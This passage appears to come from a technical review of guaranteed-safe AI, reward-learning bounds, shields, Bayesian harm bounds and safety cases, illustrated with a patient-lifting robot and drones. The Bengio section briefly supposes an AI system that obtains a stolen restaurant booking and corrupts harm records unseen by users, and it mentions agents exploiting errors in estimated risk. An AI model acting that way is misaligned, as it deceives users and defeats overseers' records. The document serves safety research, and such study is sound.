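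A learned reward could serve as the specification, but Dalrymple and colleagues see serious difficulties: the data may not identify the reward, the result is sensitive to the assumed choice model, and people can't interpret what the system has learned. They write that reward learning needs much more work before it can be a reliable source of specifications. Their proposal therefore offers a way to replace part of the inferred reward with requirements that people can write down, such as a limit on force, but it does not repair a bound on inferred reward. In their ranking, the most ambitious kind of specification encodes everything humans might want in every context.

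### The gap between the model and the world

Critics believe most of the risk lies in what the world model leaves out. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, cites the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. Eliminating the software risk entirely would reduce a 50 per cent chance of failure to 40 per cent.

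Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection and notes that biologists still can't explain a lot of human RNA. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. A proof about a chatbot on a distant server would be even harder to connect to the real system.

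As one commenter on Dickson's post points out, nobody needs to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesiser that refuses to make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues list such a machine among the easier goals, but they also propose an AI system that would keep the risk of harmful applications below a set limit for any sequence. Dickson's objection applies to that system.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. Their first reply is that a certificate can include uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe under the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 per cent, this bound is 37 per cent for 1,000 steps and 95 per cent for 50. Verifying more often therefore helps, but somebody still has to justify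 the 0.1 per cent figure.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. That conclusion does not quite follow for a model that people can inspect. A system can succeed by predicting the results of one plan, and it can use knowledge that nobody else can read. A safety proof has to cover every relevant side effect of everything the system might do.

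Their most general reply is that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer a stated model to an unstated one, but it doesn't make the stated model more likely to be adequate.

Finally, they suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching it off when the world model's predictions fail. A robot holding a patient can't simply switch off, so it would need a backup that can lower the patient safely. Monitoring also can't reveal an error in something the robot doesn't measure.

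### Better provers, the same assumptions

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. In ongoing work, Young proves that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe proposal, offers a possible answer in the comments on Dickson's post. He argues that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. His main aim is to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attack.

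Another commenter replied that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors against each other. Proving that the program never damages anyone else's system is much harder, because the specification must first list every way to damage those systems, so the problem of the missing feature arises again.

In the same discussion, Omohundro pointed out that AI systems were rapidly getting better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which makes the verifier less of an obstacle. Dickson had expected AI to help with proving but saw little evidence that it would soon help as much with modelling and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications too, for instance by finding cases where two specifications give different results. But even with a better prover, a theorem applies to the real robot only if its premises are true of that robot.

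A recent example is shielding, in which a separate program called a shield replaces an AI system's unsafe actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual shields for probabilistic safety don't guarantee it even within the model. These shields check each action separately, and two actions that each pass can together exceed the permitted risk.

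The paper's shields guarantee the limit, but it proves that no shield can do so without sometimes interfering with a safe policy. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, a risky action in either room always causes an accident, and the permitted risk is 50 per cent. A policy may then take the risky action in one room but not in both. When the robot is in the first room, the shield has no way to determine what the robot would have done in the second. The guarantee holds "within the assumed model", as Heck and colleagues put it, so the second term of the decomposition remains.

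### A bound over all plausible theories

A certificate can also cover many world models at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare these models to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If we average their predictions, the other members could outweigh the one who foresees harm, so it is safer to act on the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that remain plausible.

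To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let τ\* be the true theory and x the action under consideration. With probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, τ\*) ≤ the largest P(harm | x, τ) among the theories τ that the method keeps

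at every time and for every action, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of τ\*)

The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior does not rise on average when the data come from that theory. The chance that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's posterior always stays above δ times its prior, and so above α, so the method keeps it.

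Suppose three theories about a new lift started with equal priors:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the lift injures a patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.5% | 1% |
| C | 0.5% | 30% |

The average chance of injury is 0.3 per cent. With δ = 5 per cent, α can be just under 0.017, which excludes theory C and gives a bound of 1 per cent. With δ = 1 per cent, α has to be below 0.0033, so theory C is included and the bound rises to 30 per cent.

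Although the method uses a posterior, this is a confidence bound for any true theory with enough prior weight, so it avoids the low coverage that credible bounds have in extreme cases. But the bound can be very cautious. If δ is 5 per cent, someone who gives the true theory a prior of one in a million has to keep every theory with a posterior above about one in 20 million.

If the true theory is not on the list, its prior is zero, so no positive α meets the condition and the theorem gives no guarantee. Requiring the true theory to be on the list is another form of the realizability assumption. When that assumption fails, the posterior favours whichever listed theory best predicts the observations, and that theory could still badly underestimate harm.

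They tested the bound in a game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. The true theory was one of 1,024 with equal priors. When α was close to zero, the bound rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. For options with a true 50 per cent chance of explosion, the bound usually underestimated the danger when α was large. The theorem does not cover such large values, because with 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5 per cent, it requires α to be below 0.00005.

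The method can also handle one kind of ambiguity that data can't resolve. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit them equally well, and with a small enough α the method will very probably keep both. An AI system that follows the more cautious theory could then avoid interfering with the records. But once the records are wrong, they count as evidence against the theory that predicts harm, and the guarantee no longer applies. This happens when users approve of a stolen restaurant booking without knowing how the system got it.

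Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems, including how to calculate the posterior, how to limit excessive caution, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimated risk.

### How safety engineers handle confidence

Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft have long had to judge arguments as well as machines. Many write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who is sure to degree 1 − x that a system's chance of failure per use is below y. In the worst case, the overall chance of failure is

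x + y − xy

With x at 10 per cent and y at 1 per cent, the result is again 10.9 per cent. To be certain of a failure rate below one in 1,000, an expert with evidence for one in 10,000 must be 99.91 per cent confident in that evidence. Stricter targets require confidence of over 99.999 per cent, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubt real experts would ever claim.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident that its chance of failure was below one in 100. Their average estimate of that chance was still about one in 100, because it included the small possibility that the system was much worse.

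*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how successful use reduces this doubt. The table gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next use for an expert who starts 90 or 99 per cent confident that the true chance is below 0.05 per cent.

| Uses without failure | 90% confident at the start | 99% confident at the start |
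|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The first success has such a large effect because the worst case at the start is a system that always fails. After that, the figures approach 0.05 per cent but never go below it, unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults.

These results assume that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure. The second assumption often fails when the bound is on inferred reward. If the score does not measure shoulder support, 1,000 lifts with good scores are no evidence about harm to shoulders, so a 10 per cent doubt about that harm stays at 10 per cent. The table would apply again if there were an independent record of injuries.

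Engineers who find a missing feature may want to add it and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing.

Relying less on the uncertain part can also help. Experts reviewing the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of one in 10,000. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Later tests supported the revised figure with high confidence. A hospital could similarly accept a weaker bound for the robot if a nurse stands ready to take over.

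### Safety cases for frontier AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied such methods to an argument that an advanced AI system can't help people carry out serious cyberattacks. They examined a small part of it, with seven components that all had to be true. Being 95 per cent confident in that part's conclusion requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

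Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the components are independent. Adding the doubts avoids that assumption and gives almost the same answer here, because seven doubts of 0.7 per cent total 4.9 per cent. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the framework that Barrett and colleagues used, describes adding doubts as sound but often highly conservative. In one of Barrett and colleagues' illustrations, the doubts were larger and added up to more than 100 per cent, so the method gave no confidence in the conclusion.

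A bound on inferred reward depends on at least five components: the prior, the human-choice model, the features, the calculation, and the assumption that the robot will work in conditions like those it learned in. With 95 per cent confidence in each, the confidence in all five together is 77 per cent if they are independent, and at least 75 per cent however they are related. These figures give the confidence that the bound is valid, before subtracting its own 5 per cent chance of error.

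Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi process, a method for collecting expert judgements, so that others could reproduce the resulting probabilities. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve a safety case. They recommend that outside reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) likewise treats probability as only one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, critical examination and remaining risks.

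Adding a second argument for the same conclusion can reduce doubt more than refining the first. Safety engineers call this adding another leg. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that did this. The analysis gave reasons to think that black holes would decay and that any stable ones would keep an electric charge. It also used the survival of dense stars to show that, if both claims were wrong, the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 per cent. But if half of the doubt about each argument concerns the same feature, which both leave out, that chance rises to over 5 per cent.

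## Ways to test or relax the assumptions

Engineers can test a premise on data that would contradict it if it were false, or replace it with a weaker premise and accept a looser bound. Adding a second argument doesn't remove the need to examine the premises of the first, because both arguments fail if they leave out the same feature.

### Predicting new choices

In a predictive check, the engineer holds back some of a person's choices, uses the posterior to calculate how probable each one is, and compares these predictions with what the person did. The result depends heavily on which choices the engineer holds back.

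The nurses would accept a two-minute delay for a gentle lift. The engineer who wrongly assumed β = 5 concluded that they would accept only 0.4 minutes, yet perfectly predicted their further choices between equally long lifts. Suppose the engineer holds back ten choices in which the gentle lift takes one minute longer. The fitted model predicts that nurses will choose it 5 per cent of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−5 × (0.4 − 1))) is 0.047, but they choose it 73 per cent of the time. Under the fitted model, the probability of seven or more gentle choices out of ten is below one in ten million, so ten choices are enough to expose the error.

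Engineers can check stated probabilities in the same way. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) forecasts where a person will move and counts how often the true position falls inside the predicted interval. The 90 and 95 per cent intervals contained the true position about as often as stated.

Good coverage over all movements can hide poor coverage of a rare kind of movement. Suppose the patient faints in 1 per cent of lifts, and a model predicts the nurse's choice correctly 90 per cent of the time in ordinary lifts but only 50 per cent in these emergencies. Its overall accuracy is 89.6 per cent. With 1,000 held-out choices, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, so the engineer cannot distinguish this model from one that is right 90 per cent of the time in all lifts. Only about ten of the 1,000 choices come from emergencies, yet emergencies may cause most of the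 injuries.

The engineer could instead stage 100 emergencies with a mannequin, which would easily distinguish a rate of 50 per cent from one of 90 per cent. But the engineer would need to know which situations matter most, and nurses may act differently when no patient is at risk. Even a good result would not distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour.

### Simulating people who break the rules

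Tests usually simulate demonstrators who follow the same human-choice model that the robot assumes. A stress test leaves the robot's model unchanged but simulates people who depart from it. Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who sometimes moved at random, and Hong and colleagues simulated people who misjudged the odds that a move would not go as intended.

In the first ward example, the robot assumes β = 5, watches two lifts and reports a bound on its loss. The bound fails only if the nurse twice chooses the lift that is worse by her own standards.

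| Simulated nurse | How often the bound fails |
|---|---|
| β = 5, as the robot assumes | 3.3% |
| β = 4 | 5.4% |
| β = 2 | 12.6% |
| β = 1 | 18.1% |
| β = 5 for the first lift, then repeats it from habit | 18.2% |

The failure rate exceeds 5 per cent once the nurse's β drops below about 4.15, so the hospital needs to know β quite accurately. The nurse in the last row has the right β, but the robot counts her second lift as new evidence even though it adds no information.

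A stress test shows how much of a given flaw the bound can tolerate, but only for flaws the engineer thought to simulate. The bound still depends on the human-choice model.

### Testing the trained robot

A hospital may not care how accurately the robot models nurses, as long as the robot acts as they want. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a short test for a trained robot, which they compare to a driving test. They call a policy ε-aligned if its loss is at most ε from every starting state. The tester looks for the smallest set of questions that keeps the false-positive rate, the probability that a robot with a larger loss passes, at or below a chosen limit. The test requires no assumption about how the robot learned.

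A few questions can be enough if the robot acts optimally under some reward w′·φ and shares the features φ with the tester. Whenever action *a* is best by the tester's reward and *b* is not, the robot's weights must satisfy

w′·(Φ_a − Φ_b) > 0

where Φ_a and Φ_b are the feature counts that the tester's best policy would accumulate after starting with each action. For the slow and quick lifts, the feature differences are 0.5 in gentleness and −0.5 in speed. A tester who cares most about gentleness therefore needs only one answer, that the robot prefers the slow lift. In a grid world with dangerous water, Brown, Schneider and colleagues needed two questions to verify any such robot: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep crossing ordinary cells, and whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

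These few answers cover situations the tester never tries, because they restrict the reward weights, which determine what the robot does everywhere. That reasoning fails if the robot's answers and actions don't come from the same reward. If the tester can only ask what a policy would do in a given state, no test can prove exact alignment, because the policy may act differently the next time.

For such policies, one of the paper's suggestions is to test critical states, where the best action's expected return exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. This focuses the questions on high-stakes choices, such as those in which a patient faints. In the experiments, this method produced many redundant questions and needed a carefully tuned threshold. Whether a state is critical also depends on the tester's reward, so if that reward gives no weight to vases, a state next to a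 vase will not count.

Few people can write down their reward, so in a driving task the researchers inferred it from answers to preference questions and used those answers to build the test. With a simulated person, the best tests sorted rewards into aligned and misaligned with 100 per cent accuracy, and one of them had six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72 per cent. If that accuracy were the same for aligned and misaligned robots, a pass would lower the probability that a robot is misaligned from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

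The researchers call the shared linear features their biggest assumption. They suggest that methods for detecting missing features could make it more reasonable.

### Predictions that spread out after a surprise

Tests before deployment can't cover everything a person will do, so some robots adjust how much they rely on the human-choice model as they work. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small drone flying around a walking person. The drone treats β as a measure of how well its model currently explains the person's movements. After each step the person takes, the drone uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate β.

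Suppose a woman is five metres from where the drone expects her to go, and she can step one metre towards it, left, right or back. Fisac and colleagues score each step as the negative of the total distance she would walk if she took it, which gives −5 for a step forward, −6.1 for a step to either side and −7 for a step back. At β = 10, a step to the left has a probability of about one in 59,000. At β = 0.05, all four steps are nearly equally likely, and the step to the left has a probability of 25 per cent.

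She has walked straight so far, so the drone gives β = 10 a probability of 99 per cent. She then steps left to avoid a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about. The probability of β = 0.05 rises from 1 per cent to

(0.01 × 0.249) / (0.01 × 0.249 + 0.99 × 0.000017) = 99.3 per cent

The table shows the predictions for her next step, ignoring the slight change in the direction of her goal.

| Next step | Before the surprise | After it |
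|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 99.3% | 26.8% |
| Left | 0.25% | 24.8% |
| Right | 0.25% | 24.8% |
| Back | 0.24% | 23.7% |

The drone in the study rejects plans with a collision probability above 1 per cent. Before the surprise, it would have accepted a plan to fly through the spot on the person's left, but now it has to find another path. If she returns to walking straight, the prediction narrows again.

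Fisac and colleagues replayed 48 walks by 16 people to a simulated drone and compared this method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked around a spill that the model didn't include, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer. When people headed for a goal that the model didn't include, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone arrived several seconds sooner.

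The calculated collision probability also tends to be too low, because it is the highest probability at any single moment of the flight, not the probability of a collision at some point during it. If ten moments each carry a 1 per cent risk, the calculation gives 1 per cent, while the true figure could be as high as 10 per cent. The researchers argue that frequent replanning makes up for this.

Later work made the method faster and more general. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply it to neural networks that predict how other drivers will steer and accelerate. They divide the prediction's variance by β, so a β of 0.25 doubles its standard deviation. In one simulated case, a car detected a possible collision with a driver making a U-turn two seconds earlier than it would have with a fixed β, and stopped in time. Lu, Bui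 and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, infer β and each person's goal together, 125 times a second, and demonstrate this on a real robot moving among several people.

A robot that learns during an encounter can also become confident too soon. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated car that doesn't know whether the person crossing the road is walking or riding a Segway. Its safety filter, a program that overrides dangerous actions, rules out a possibility once its probability falls below a threshold, such as 20 per cent. If the car wrongly rules out the Segway, it no longer guards against speeds of up to 8 metres per second. A simulated adversary learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain.

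Hu therefore certifies the filter only where the car's inference is likely to be reliable. The certificate builds on a method that simulates many encounters and counts the failures. It allows for errors in both the inference and the filter, but it applies only to the simulated opponent. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) similarly depends on a learned model of human behaviour for its calibration data, although its safety margin changes during use.

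All these methods predict where people will go, not how much they would mind a result. They don't assume a fixed β, but they still rely on a designer's list of possible movements.

### Giving each observation less weight

When a posterior is too narrow, an engineer can widen it by tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0.25 four observations count as one. If the data outweigh the prior, the interval becomes 1/√η times as wide. In the earlier example, the true standard deviation of the measurements was 2 but the assumed value was 1, so the 95 per cent interval contained the true mean only 67 per cent of the time. Setting η to 0.25 doubles the interval's width and restores 95 per cent coverage.

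Nobody knows the right η in advance. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) builds on a method that creates many perturbed versions of the data and computes an interval from each. The engineer then chooses the η at which about 95 per cent of the intervals contain the original estimate. This normally requires a new random walk for every version of the data and every η. Sugasawa instead gives each observation a random weight and reuses the samples from one walk for as long as they remain informative. He describes the justification as heuristic and doesn't prove that the chosen η gives the stated coverage.

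Tempering corrects the width of an interval but doesn't move its centre to the right value. Suppose 20 nurses each give the same answer 50 times, and the engineer sets η to 1/50 so that the 1,000 answers count as 20. To find this η from the data, the engineer would have to apply the random weights to whole nurses instead of single answers. With the wrong β of 5, the interval for the value of a gentle lift widens about sevenfold, from 0.36–0.44 minutes to roughly 0.13–0.67, but is still far from the true value of 2.

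### Planning for the bad part of the posterior

A robot can use its uncertainty about the reward to choose a safer policy. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average return over the posterior) + (1 − λ) × (average return over its worst 5 per cent)

The user can adjust the 5 per cent, and λ sets how much weight average performance gets. The robot ignores risk when λ = 1 and considers only the worst part of the posterior when λ = 0.

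After one slow lift in the first ward example, the posterior probability is 82 per cent for the gentle reward and 18 per cent for the speedy one. A robot that always lifts slowly has an average return of 0.71, but only 0.42 under the speedy reward. If it lifts slowly 40 per cent of the time and quickly otherwise, its return is 0.60 under both rewards. The formula selects the slow policy when λ is above 0.61 and the mixture when it is below. Full protection against the bad case therefore lowers the average return by 0.11.

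An engineer can be equally cautious about the human-choice model. After two slow lifts, averaging over β = 5 and β = 1 gave an 82 per cent probability that gentleness matters most, while the worst case is 65 per cent. The worst-case figure is lower, but the hospital can use it without deciding how plausible each β is. It still has to trust that the true β lies in the range. Neither kind of caution helps if the true reward is missing from the set of candidates.

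### Reporting the bound for a range of departures

Instead of choosing one range, an engineer can report how the bound changes as the range grows. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, do this for records of past decisions in which people may have acted on information that nobody wrote down. They assume that the true odds of each past action differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Γ:

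1/Γ ≤ (true odds) / (estimated odds) ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means the estimates are exactly right. If a policy always takes an action with an estimated probability of one half, each recorded case has a weight between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, and the cautious calculation gives bad outcomes the largest weight.

This can be applied to the nurses who secretly reserved quick lifts for sturdy patients. Their recorded quick lifts averaged 0.84, although a robot that lifted everybody quickly would average 0.6. With unlimited records, the lower limits on the robot's average score are:

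| Γ | Lower limit on the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 4.5 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.60 |

If the hospital requires an average of at least 0.70, the case for the robot fails once Γ exceeds 4.5. The true Γ in this example is 9, because nurses lifted 90 per cent of sturdy patients quickly (odds of 9 to 1) and the analyst estimated 50 per cent for everybody (odds of 1 to 1). The analyst can't learn this from the records, but somebody who knows the ward can judge whether the estimated odds of a quick lift might be wrong by a factor of 4.5.

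Ek and colleagues bound the outcome for the next person instead of the average outcome. Using a survey of 1,107 Americans, they compared eating fish more than 12 times a month with eating it at most once. On the high-fish diet, women's expected blood mercury was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guideline of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But they could certify only that about 80 per cent of women would stay below 8 if Γ was 1, and about 50 per cent if it was 3. On the low-fish diet, the figure was about 95 per cent throughout. The advantage of eating less fish therefore holds even when Γ is 3, while the high-fish diet looks much less safe than its average suggests.

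In simulations where the true Γ was 2, limits calculated with Γ = 1 were false too often. Those calculated with Γ = 3 held but were quite conservative, and collecting four times as much data didn't make them less so. The researchers recommend trying values of Γ up to the largest at which the limit is still informative.

A bound on inferred reward can be reported in the same way. In the two-lift example, the robot assumes that the nurse's odds of choosing the better lift are about 4.5 to 1. The bound fails more than 5 per cent of the time once the true odds fall below 3.5 to 1, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.29. The guarantee can then be stated as "95 per cent, provided the nurse's odds are right to within a factor of 1.29", which is much more informative to a hospital than "95 per cent" alone because it shows how wrong the assumed odds can be before the guarantee fails.

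### Keeping the error in the formula

Some theorems put the error of a premise into the bound itself. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider rewards that depend on something hidden, as when a lift's quality depends on whether the patient is in pain. The robot estimates the probability of pain from what it can see, using a learned model, and then fits a reward to people's comparisons. The limit on the error in the reward weights has the form

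(sampling error) + (belief error) + (regularisation error)

The belief error comes from assigning wrong probabilities to the hidden state, and the regularisation error comes from a term that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons reduce only the sampling error. When the belief error is small, the belief and regularisation errors together shrink with the square root of the error in the probabilities, so halving their sum requires cutting the error in the probabilities to a quarter.

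This removes the assumption that the robot knows the hidden state but still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a linear reward. The sampling and belief terms also both contain a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in each recording. With ten steps and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the factor is about 485 million. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which errors extra data can reduce than for calculating a bound.

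Guaranteeing that a safety constraint holds sometimes requires much less than an accurate model. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and its guarantee requires only that the true next state always lies in that set. Suppose a robot's hand is 5 centimetres from a patient's shoulder. If the model predicts a movement of between 1 and 4 centimetres, the hand can't hit the shoulder, however likely each distance is. If the predicted range is 1 to 6 centimetres, the robot has to stay where it is, even if it would have moved only 3. As the robot gathers data, the ranges narrow and it can safely do more. The method had no safety violations in classic control tasks. It assumes the rule defining an unsafe state is already known, so it doesn't address uncertainty about what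 people want.

Small errors in a learned model can add up, so the error allowed at each step shrinks as the robot plans further ahead. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) studies a shield that learns how the environment behaves and switches to a backup policy when an action is too risky. For the shield to judge risk correctly over H steps, the learned probabilities for each step may be wrong by at most ε/H, where ε is the total error allowed. If ε is 1 per cent, the limit is 0.1 per cent for ten steps and 0.001 per cent for 1,000. The number of observations needed grows with H², so planning 100 times as far ahead takes about 10,000 times as many. The method also needs somebody to label the unsafe states.

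A bound on policy loss can include an error term for the reward. Suppose the part of the true reward that the calculation leaves out changes the value of any policy by at most e. Then

true loss ≤ calculated loss + 2e

because the best policy may be worth e more than the calculation says, and the robot's policy e less. If the calculated bound is 0.05 and the hospital tolerates a loss of 0.15, it can accept an e of up to 0.05. The demonstrations don't determine e, but nurses and patients can discuss whether an omission such as shoulder support is likely to matter that much.

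### A format for reporting a bound

A report on a bound should state the bounded quantity, the kind of probability involved, and the premises. For each premise, it should also state which tests the premise has passed and how wrong it could be before the conclusion fails.

For example, Brown and Niekum bound the average policy loss at 0.133 after nine demonstrations in an 81-cell grid world, in units where the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1. The probability is a credible one, covering 95 per cent of the reward posterior, with a separate allowance for simulation error. Suppose a user tolerates a loss of 0.2.

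| Premise | Test so far | Departure that could overturn the result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior over the weights | Bounds with α = 0.95 held in 98% of simulated cases, with true weights from the same prior | Unknown; Brown and Niekum left other priors to later work |
| Boltzmann choices with β = 100 | The same simulations, with demonstrators who moved optimally | Random moves: at 20% random and β = 50, the bounds were often too low |
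| The eight terrain types determine the reward | None; the simulation makes this true | An omission that changes a policy's value by more than about 0.03 |
| The robot works in the world where it learned | None; the simulation makes this true | Actions with different results, if they make the policy worse |

The 0.03 comes from the previous formula, since half the gap between 0.2 and 0.133 is 0.034.

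An engineer who expects some random moves can lower β to 10 or less and accept a looser bound. To address the third row of the table, the engineer would have to ask people what the terrain types leave out.

Trinh and colleagues measured both the share of suboptimal demonstrations that the robot they studied tolerates and the share that real teachers gave it. A report on that robot could therefore include more about human error, but its entry for features would still be "none".
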